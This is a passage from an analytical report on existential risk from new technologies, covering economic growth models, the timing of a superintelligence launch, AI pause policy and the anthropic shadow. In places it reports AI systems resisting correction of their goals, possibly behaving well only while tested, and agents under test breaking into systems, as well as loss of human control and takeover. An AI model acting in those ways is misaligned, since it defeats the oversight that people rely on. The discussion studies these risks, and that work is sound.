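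One commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, suspected that the case for speeding up growth would fail if the peak in risk were high enough. The commenter is right over any period that people normally plan for. Over unlimited time, the case still holds against a permanent freeze as long as the total risk stays finite, because the freeze ends in certain catastrophe.

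The gain from the leap is also small enough for other effects to cancel it. The leap lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.011, so it would do more harm than good if it carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%.

### When the danger comes from new steps

That one-off danger is a transition risk, and the argument for speed is weaker where most of the risk is of this kind. In Gan's model, each risky experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, so the pace of progress doesn't change the total transition risk. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in his models of dangerous technology, including one about AI. Stopping for good does lower the total, because the later experiments never happen.

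Experiments may also be more dangerous when many happen at once, for example because regulators can't keep up. In that case, doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the yearly hazard from experiments, so faster progress increases total transition risk while it reduces total state risk. The invented numbers below assume a state risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that is 0.025% a year at 2% growth and rises with the square of the growth rate. Each row gives the cumulative hazard over the time technology takes to double.

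| Growth rate | Years to double | From state risk | From transition risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 6.9% | 0.4% | 7.4% |
| 2% | 35 | 3.5% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| 4% | 17 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 8% | 9 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

The safest growth rate in this example is 4%. If the transition risk at 2% growth were 0.4% a year instead, the safest rate would be 1%. Under this rule, the world is growing too fast whenever its transition risk exceeds its state risk, but nobody has measured either risk.

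In the newest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the trade-off between the two kinds of risk can make the risk-minimising growth rate finite, but that this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a business newsletter). They add in the abstract that the rate "may easily be high", and that growth below it involves no trade-off between consumption and safety. This is more cautious than the 2024 version, in which they said that people concerned only with survival should often welcome technological advances. The risk-minimising rate could be above zero and still be well below today's growth rate.

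In the 2024 model, the planner responds to faster progress with stricter safety rules. Once safety spending has begun, an acceleration can therefore lower total risk, even if running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous. This result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses fits that assumption because it costs the same however many laboratories are active, but protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their work is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk.

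### Safety that takes its own time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which their main conclusion fails even for state risk. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², regardless of technology. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster, with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain.

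Some safeguards might behave like this. Governments need time to negotiate treaties and build trust. Many precautions around nuclear weapons followed accidents, and if more powerful weapons had arrived faster, there would have been less time to learn from each accident. But some safeguards depend on technology, as arms control treaties depended on satellites.

Stern's data on sulphur emissions don't show how faster growth worldwide would affect pollution, which is the kind of growth that the argument about existential risk concerns. He found that emissions fell with time and rose with growth, which seems to fit the example, but his method compares countries. A country that grows faster than its neighbours gets cleaner power stations from abroad at about the same time as they do. If the whole world had grown faster, engineers might have developed that equipment sooner.

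### Thorstad on the time of perils

Thorstad, who complained that supporters of the time of perils hypothesis had mostly just asserted it, has also shown that the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on it. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, if risk is high in every century, reducing it in this one is less valuable, because humanity will probably not last long enough to enjoy the benefit.

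If each century that humanity survives is worth one unit, a constant risk of one in six per century gives the future an expected value of five units, and removing all the risk from this century raises that to six. If the constant risk is one in a hundred, removing this century's risk raises the value from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. But if the risk falls to one in 10,000 per century after this one, removing a one in six risk now gains nearly 1,700 centuries. People who want to make existential risk a global priority because the future is so large therefore need the time of perils hypothesis, or something close to it, to be true.

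Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the economic argument for the time of perils hypothesis, in which consumption causes danger and work on safety reduces it. Thorstad objected that this describes climate change fairly well, since people emit carbon by consuming, but not the risks that believers in the hypothesis fear most. Engineered viruses and advanced AI are dangerous because of what people learn to do, so a society could become less safe every year even if its consumption stopped growing.

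Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model, the hazard rises with technology, and it would keep rising at a fixed level of consumption if nobody paid for more safety. This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a related problem remains because the same variable, A, measures both how dangerous technology is and how much a society could consume. Software for designing viruses could become a hundred times more capable while adding almost nothing to national income, so the danger would grow without the wealth that is supposed to pay for controlling it.

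The model also assumes that β is greater than α, so spending all the gains from growth on safety always lowers the hazard. If that is false, humanity is not saved at any growth rate unless consumption falls to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and point out that speeding up or slowing down growth would then make no difference. They offer no direct evidence that β is greater than α.

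### Rivals and real governments

Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, criticised the first version for treating the world's safety policy as the choice of a single planner. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, because nobody gains from a world in which everyone can destroy everyone else. Governments built them because they feared each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the richest societies in history when they had the most warheads, so greater wealth alone did not make them give the weapons up. One reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum post about that version, agreed with Shulman in the comments and thought others were giving too much weight to a simple model.

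A rough extension of the 2024 model suggests how much rivalry could matter. Suppose ten equal countries each control a tenth of the hazard and count only the lives of their own citizens. Each country then gets a tenth of the benefit from its own spending on safety, so it starts spending about eighty years later than the planner. The hazard peaks near 0.9% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely falls from 65% to about 10%.

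Rivalry of this kind makes the odds much worse but does not reverse the advice about speed. The ten countries still become more careful as they get richer, so the hazard still depends on the level of technology, and moving through the dangerous levels faster lowers the total risk. Speed does harm if it makes the rivalry worse, or if the countries need a fixed number of years to reach an agreement. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft with two simple models, finds that competitors eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, though often with a worse result than they could have reached by cooperating. That supports the idea that wealth can calm a rivalry, but only where the rivals are racing for wealth. A government that fears conquest may keep racing as it gets richer, since its enemy is getting richer too.

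Real governments also fall short of the ideal for reasons unrelated to rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that countries spend far less on preventing existential catastrophe than even an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on such prevention in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true effort is much larger, because his figure leaves out output lost to regulation and spending that also guards against smaller disasters.

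Their answer to the general complaint is that policy needn't be perfect. If governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption in roughly the right way, growth has the hidden benefit of making them do so sooner. Slowing growth makes humanity safer only if the failure of policy is severe and lasting enough to outweigh this benefit. They concede that such a failure could overturn their result, and they call for research on how governments regulate risky technology. They also reject the conclusion that technology needs little regulation, which some enthusiasts for growth might draw from their work. In their model, growth makes the world safer mainly because it brings strict rules sooner.

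## Advanced artificial intelligence

If economic growth makes the world safer, it does so over a century or more. Superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field, might make it safer within a few years, if it didn't destroy humanity first. In this section, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI, though some of the calculations below cover only extinction.

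### A single large risk, or one that lasts

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats superintelligence mainly as a transition risk. The risk jumps when someone first creates such a system, but does not grow afterward. By then, either the catastrophe has happened, or the system is aligned (it pursues the goals people meant it to have) and powerful enough to prevent every later catastrophe, from asteroids to engineered viruses.

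McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. Delay also exposes humanity to other existential risks for longer. Natural risks add only about 0.0001% a year, which is too little to justify hurrying. He concluded that humanity should speed up AI development only if all the other existential risks together exceeded about 1% a year.

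The break-even point on his figures is actually 2%, because a disaster during the wait destroys a future that had only a 50% chance of surviving the launch. Ord's estimates imply that all risks other than AI total less than 0.1% a year, far below either figure, so on these numbers delay is clearly better. But the one-point yearly improvement is a guess, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on it.

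The opposing view is that AI may leave a lasting risk of its own. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give the probability of an AI catastrophe as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the main decisions in society. The term p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If all four are set at 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 19%, and a third of that comes from systems that were well aligned at first.

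A well-aligned system could go wrong later in several ways. Its goals might shift as it rewrites its own software, or the rapid growth it brings might have side effects that people notice only after many years. It might also resist correction, because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to stop anyone changing that goal. Growiec and Prettner note that researchers saw such resistance in Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Their argument implies that surviving the launch would not prove that the danger had passed, but it doesn't show how large the later risk is. Nobody has asked experts to estimate the four probabilities separately, and the two economists offer only illustrations.

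### How long to wait

In 2021 Damon Binder used a deliberately simple model to work out the best time to launch advanced AI. According to the summary in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the model weighs the state risk that builds up while the world waits against the transition risk of the launch, and assumes that a safe launch ends all existential risk.

Let h be the background hazard from everything except the AI, and p(t) the chance that a launch in year t causes a catastrophe. Humanity gets through safely with probability

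e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)).

Each extra year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a share h. It also raises the second factor, the chance of a safe launch, by the yearly fall in launch risk divided by that chance. Waiting pays as long as the rise is larger than the loss, so the best moment to launch is when

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) = h.

If the launch risk shrinks at a steady rate r, the yearly fall is rp, and the condition becomes p = h/(h + r). Suppose the launch risk is 10% today and shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the world should wait 23 years, until the launch risk is about 1%. With a background hazard of 1% a year, it should wait roughly one year, until the launch risk is about 9%.

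| Time of launch | Chance of safety if the hazard is 0.1% a year | Chance of safety if the hazard is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| After 1 year | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| After 23 years | 96.7% | 78.7% |

A tenfold mistake about the background hazard therefore adds risk whether the estimate is too high or too low. Launching after one year when the hazard is really 0.1% adds about six percentage points of avoidable risk, and waiting 23 years when it is really 1% adds about eleven. Rivals may also disagree about when to launch without either being mistaken. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard to its own survival than humanity does, so it may rationally launch at a risk of 9% when everyone else would be better off if it waited.

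Binder's rule changes if the AI leaves a residual hazard, as Growiec and Prettner fear. Over any fixed period, the rule then depends on the difference between the hazard before launch and the hazard after it. If AI cuts the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year instead of to zero, the best wait in the example grows from 23 years to 30. If it leaves the hazard at 0.1% or more, no launch date helps, because launching only adds risk.

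### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the lives of people who already exist, and favours much less delay. He argues that building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill him anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

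His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

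that is, when x is below about 97%.

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. But the threshold remains substantial even if the treatments are unlikely to work. If there is only a 10% chance of the 1,400 years, and otherwise people who survive the launch still have 40, the threshold is 77%. At a 1% chance it is 25%, because even a small chance of so many extra years is valuable.

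Few people choose only between now and never, so Bostrom then allows the launch risk to fall over time. The best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the launch risk today and r is the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. The formula gives these waits:

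| Launch risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait before launching advanced AI makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If safety research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Caring less about later years lengthens the wait. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, a 3% discount rate extends the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years.

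Binder's rule and Bostrom's formula differ mainly in what they count as the background hazard. Binder's rule uses the chance that humanity is destroyed, perhaps 0.1% a year, while Bostrom's formula uses the chance that a given person dies of any cause, which he sets at 2.5% a year. If the launch risk is 10% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's rule gives a wait of 23 years and Bostrom's formula gives no wait.

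The 2.5% figure also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant annual death rate that gives people 40 more years on average, but real death rates start low and rise with age. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. With realistic death rates, the optimal wait for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year is roughly nine years, not eight months. Bostrom's comparison of now with never still holds after this correction, but his case for short delays is much weaker.

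### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a laboratory has built a system capable of superintelligence but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, watch how it fails, and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

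A pause is most valuable during those early months. Suppose the launch risk is 20% when the system is ready, and research cuts it at a rate of 90% a year for six months, to about 6%, before progress slows to 10% a year. At the slower rate, on Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19%. The risk is already below that when progress slows, so the best pause lasts exactly six months. In most of his scenarios the best pause is between a few months and a few years. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many scenarios he would speed up the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner.

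In another version, he lets the decision depend on tests. The launch risk is unknown at first and equally likely to be 1%, 99% or any of five levels in between, with an average of 50%. Each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. Such tests easily expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also work only if a dangerous system doesn't behave well just because it is being tested.

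### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations, which surprised him because Bostrom's earlier work had helped to establish the idea that the far future matters enormously. Whether people who don't yet exist should count is a question for population ethics, but even a modest concern for them changes the result. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%.

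Bostrom openly restricts his analysis to people alive today and leaves future generations to later work. In reply to critics, he said he would not endorse this view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a broader one. He added that governments already act more as if they serve living citizens than all possible future people. That is probably true, but it doesn't follow that governments would accept a large chance of human extinction in return for longer lives.

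Consent is a separate problem, because a laboratory that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, whereas a surgeon asks the patient. Haggstrom would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before any launch, and he points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

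The best launch date should also vary a great deal from person to person. With a launch risk of 50% that falls 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. He accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, and he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier. People also care about their relatives, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, since young people want their grandparents to live and old people want the same for their grandchildren.

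Bostrom's test uses average life expectancy, which can rise even if most people are killed. In a footnote, he allows the launch risk to be read as the expected share of people killed. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years would then pass, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without a launch. Hardly anyone would accept such a launch. The formula also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

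Other critics argue that ordinary medicine, or AI that is less general and less dangerous, might provide much of the life extension expected from superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer wait. He thinks launching superintelligence 50 years from now might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He considers such a breakthrough possible without superintelligence but notes that progress has been slow. His main calculations don't assign it a probability, though even a fair chance of it would strengthen the case for waiting.

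### How much risk is wealth worth?

Advanced AI could make people richer as well as extend their lives. In 2024, the economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. This curvature of utility also determines whether growth makes the world safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

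A simplified version shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction that ends when society switches it off. Another year of AI then adds 10% of a year's consumption but risks 1% of the value of being alive. Running the AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Suppose the ratio is six today. It rises as people get richer, and it reaches ten sooner if the curvature is higher.

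| Curvature | Time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted | Highest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | Anything short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3-fold | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2% | 8% |

With a curvature of 1, welfare has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune can justify almost any gamble. With a higher curvature, welfare approaches a ceiling, and even unlimited wealth can't justify a large risk. Economists who agreed on every fact about AI could disagree about whether to build it if they assumed different curvatures.

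Growiec and Prettner also find that unbounded utility makes a large gamble acceptable. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI if some risk always remained. They also object that Jones treats AI as a one-off risk. In his model, people can end the danger by stopping the AI, but they may be unable to stop it once it makes the important decisions.

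Jones's result changes if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom notes that society can then accept a much greater total risk. A second car is worth less than the first, but an extra decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the one before. The case for accepting a high risk of extinction therefore depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

### Safety research first

All these timing models assume some rate at which safety research reduces risk. In a November 2026 paper, Gan examines what regulators can promise when they don't know that rate. The paper covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

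Most of its numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The group judged that strict safety rules could cut this to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce the same result, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This key figure is therefore based on the group's judgment and Gan's own assumption rather than on measurement.

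Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan considers limiting the hazard to about 5% a month for the whole industry and allowing no advance to arrive more than a year late. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the limit. Bringing it down to the limit means halving it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the research needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate, no policy can meet both requirements.

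One proposal is for a laboratory to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop its models at the original pace. Because its computing power quadruples during that year, development then needs an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves seven-eighths for safety.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Value of AI services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
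| Full speed | As estimated | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% of the estimate | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As estimated | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a cheaper mix | As estimated | 8% | 4.1% |

The fall from 75% to 8% is conservative in one respect, since it compares full speed at the estimated productivity with the new policy at a lower productivity. Under the one-year plan, however, customers would get no AI services for the first 30 months. Their loss over the five years is only 13% because services return at full strength for the remaining time.

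The starting risk is also much higher than many people's estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5% to 10%. In his model, a lower starting risk doesn't change how productive the research has to be, because he lowers the monthly limit in proportion, but it does mean that giving up the services reduces risk by less.

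The learn-first plan depends even more on whether early research still works on later models. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless by the end of the period, the plan fails even at the estimated productivity. Gan's main calculation also covers danger only until the most capable AI arrives, so the 8% excludes any lasting risk from that AI.

Gan's early year of research seems to conflict with Bostrom's late pause because the two make different assumptions about research on weaker models. In Gan's model, the best time for a year's pause is the very beginning if research on weaker models is as productive as later research and keeps its value. If research becomes three times as productive by the end and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time is about nine months in, but waiting until then only lowers the final risk from 30% to 27%. After about month 16, pausing to do the usual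 amount of safety research adds more risk than it removes, because the models already in use are by then dangerous themselves.

### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, Amodei argued that a slowdown could give researchers an extra year or two to align AI systems, learn how they work inside and test them. He also thinks safety researchers can achieve much more now that they have better models to work with. If he is right, the case for a pause is stronger, but his claim doesn't show how much a month of research reduces risk.

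In August, the AI Futures Project suggested several ways to slow AI development. Governments could order a temporary stop to improvements, reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, make laboratories use older models for their own research, or limit the monthly risk each company may impose. The last option requires measuring that risk, which no one can do yet.

The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test show that a system can cause harm before its release, so a pause before deployment doesn't stop all risk while researchers study the system. The break-ins were nowhere near a catastrophe and don't establish how likely one is. Holding back a release can still help. Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview was a small version of the pause Bostrom recommends.

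Slowing AI development can increase risk if safety research achieves little, because people spend longer with dangerous models. In Gan's example, if the research achieves nothing, limiting computing power so that development takes an extra year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, making laboratories do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

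A complete stop at the start instead lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything, because computing power keeps growing and the laboratory later passes through the dangerous stages faster. Critics of pauses fear this rush, and they may be right. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the transition risk per month. If the risk more than doubles, the rush could make the pause harmful.

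Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Work may move to countries or companies that take less care, or into secret military programmes exempt from the rules. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a dangerously powerful authority, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. Most concern long or badly enforced bans, so they are weaker objections to a short pause with a clear end.

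Gan is most sympathetic to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks whichever developer leads is only a few months ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months, and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan bases his one-year limit on delay on the second estimate. If that limit were six months, safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as he estimates, up from 57%, for any policy to keep the risk below his monthly limit.

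## What the cases share and where they differ

Smallpox is the only one of the seven cases with a more or less complete history. The others are still under way or exist mainly as forecasts and models. In the table, "not shown" means the evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Case | Baseline danger | Source and length of raised risk | What brings it down | Are failures survivable? | Residual risk | Which readings hold |
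|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation | 10–20% of burials in British towns | The operation and contagion; weeks per patient | Immunity, then a safer vaccine | Yes, for society | Laboratory stocks of the virus | End-state holds, through vaccination. Total-risk holds for most patients, not shown for large cities. Timing not shown |
| Nuclear weapons | Great wars, perhaps 0.56% a year | Accidents, false alarms and crises; since 1945 | Locks, submarines, hotlines, treaties | Near misses yes, full-scale war doubtful | Roughly 0.05–0.24% a year | End-state fails for extinction, disputed for great wars. Total-risk disputed. Timing not shown |
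| Asteroid deflection | Per century, 1 in 5,000 for a billion deaths and 1 in a million for extinction | Misuse; as long as anyone can move large asteroids | Surveys, and building only when needed | Not if a large asteroid hits | Comets, undiscovered asteroids, misuse | End-state and total-risk not shown. Timing fails if warning is long |
| Pathogen research | Natural pandemics | Escapes and misuse; as long as the work or the knowledge lasts | Containment, vaccines, DNA screening | Yes in 1977, doubtful for a deadlier virus | Dangerous methods stay known | None shown for gain-of-function work |
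| Software flaws | Decades of existing flaws | Attacks before patches; perhaps a few years | A finite stock of flaws, fast patching | So far | New code, old devices, deception | End-state plausible for well-maintained code. Others not shown |
| Economic growth | About 0.1% a year (assumed) | New technology; centuries | Spending on safety | Pollution yes, extinction no | Falls towards zero in the model | All three in one model, over several centuries |
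| Advanced AI | Other existential risks, under 0.1% a year by Ord's estimates | The launch and the models in use; months to years, or lasting | Safety research and testing | So far, but perhaps not with superintelligence | Anything from none to permanent | None shown. Timing depends on how fast research lowers the risk |

The end-state reading clearly holds only for smallpox, and it holds there because vaccination replaced inoculation. A similar but smaller shift happened with nuclear weapons, when submarines took over much of the role of vulnerable bombers. In both cases much of the improvement came from a successor to the dangerous technology, so anyone forecasting that a technology will become safe should say what might replace it.

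### Six conditions for a net reduction

Six conditions affect whether a technology lowers total risk. Two of them, the size of the original danger and how long the reduction lasts, limit how much risk the technology can remove. The other four affect how much risk the dangerous period adds and whether people get through it.

The benefit of a technology is limited by the size of the danger it reduces. Smallpox was so common in towns that even crude inoculation could prevent more deaths than it caused within a couple of years. Extinction by asteroid is so rare that a very small chance of someone misusing deflection technology would cancel the benefit of preventing it. The danger must also exist independently of the technology. Coded locks on nuclear weapons made nuclear war less likely, but that can't count as a benefit of the weapons, because they created the danger.

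Even a severe danger may be worth accepting if it is brief. An inoculated patient faced a few weeks of risk and then had protection for life, whereas the risk from nuclear arsenals has no comparable end date. The period of danger can also differ between users of the same technology. A hospital that installs software patches quickly is exposed for less time than the owner of a camera that never gets updates.

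The passage of time does not lower the risk unless something specific brings it down. Developers can run out of flaws to fix in a finished program, but the supply of fraudulent messages is unlimited. In Gan's model of AI, a slowdown without useful safety research can raise the risk. Wealth alone may not lower it either, since growth increased sulphur emissions in Stern's data. If growth does reduce existential risk, it has to do so by funding particular safeguards.

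Protective uses need to spread at least as fast as harmful ones. The SATAN network scanner met this condition fairly well. Anthropic's recent searches of open-source software have not met it so far, because Anthropic has reported flaws faster than they have been patched. Nielsen sees this as a general problem, because people often defend against new threats through institutions, which change more slowly than technology. He compares the problem with fire, which is easy to start but takes suitable building materials, inspections and fire services to protect against. By 2014, this protection cost the United States more than $300 billion a year.

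Mistakes also have to be survivable, and people have to notice them. Aviation meets both requirements. After fatal accidents with the Comet, the first jet airliner, its maker strengthened the cabin against metal fatigue. Nielsen reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 over the last 50 years. A crash is obvious, and it costs the airline and the manufacturer money. Companies have much less reason to correct harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, or that fall on outsiders, such as those from air pollution. A bad enough mistake in launching a superintelligence could leave nobody able to correct it.

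Finally, the fall in risk should last without constant effort. Smallpox eradication came close, since countries could stop vaccinating and need only guard the remaining stocks of virus. Nuclear safety depends on crews, equipment and agreements that every generation has to renew, and one of those agreements, New START, has already lapsed. Software is in between, because a repaired flaw stays repaired but developers keep writing new code, which can contain new flaws.

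The six conditions have to be judged together because the importance of one can depend on another, so meeting most of them may not be enough. If there was little danger to begin with, meeting the other five can't produce a large benefit. A small one-off risk may be acceptable even if a failure would be fatal, provided that the estimate of the risk is reliable. Being able to survive mistakes matters most when the estimate is unreliable, because experience is then the main way to correct it. Estimates of the danger from AI differ widely, and a failed launch would come too late to help correct them.

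### Why the record flatters the claim

People who expect a dangerous technology to turn out well can point to smallpox inoculation, aviation or early recombinant DNA research. These examples are well known partly because they ended well. Arguments that technologies become safe after a dangerous early period seldom mention asbestos, DDT or leaded petrol, which Nielsen lists among inventions that were meant to help people but harmed millions.

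*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives an example of the same mistake. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If he had picked ten young people at random and they had all reached 100, he would have good evidence.

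This report includes each of the seven cases because somebody had already claimed that the technology would, or might, eventually make the world safer. The proportion that succeed therefore can't be used to predict whether the next one will. A fair test of risky technologies would start with everything that looked dangerous in, say, 1950, and follow all of it, including the technologies that people abandoned.

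Extinction creates a further gap in the record, because nobody would survive to describe it. Suppose a civilisation develops ten technologies, each with a 10% chance of destroying it. It has a 35% chance of surviving them all, and if it does, its historians will find no fatal failures. They would find the same if each risk had been 1%.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have prevented their existence, because nobody can observe a history that leaves no observers. The paper calls this unobservable part of possible history the "anthropic shadow".

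Their simplest example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago and may have come close to wiping out humanity. Let P be the chance of such an eruption in a million years and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this share is 1 in 11. Survivors who took it for the true chance would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record gives no reason for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

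They apply this mainly to natural hazards known from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. It matters less where there is independent evidence. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing star by counting nearby stars, without relying on Earth's history.

The argument does directly affect one technology, the particle collider. Some physicists have asked whether colliders could make empty space collapse into a different state, which would destroy the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this is not reassuring, because nobody could have observed anything else.

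### Thomas's criticism

Thomas argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than expected from the true rate. But their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel out.

To illustrate with the eruption example, suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods of a million years each and finds one eruption in the record. The table compares a true chance of 1 in 2 per period, which one might infer from the shadow argument, with 1 in 11, which matches the record.

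| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
| Both happen | 0.054% | 3.9% |

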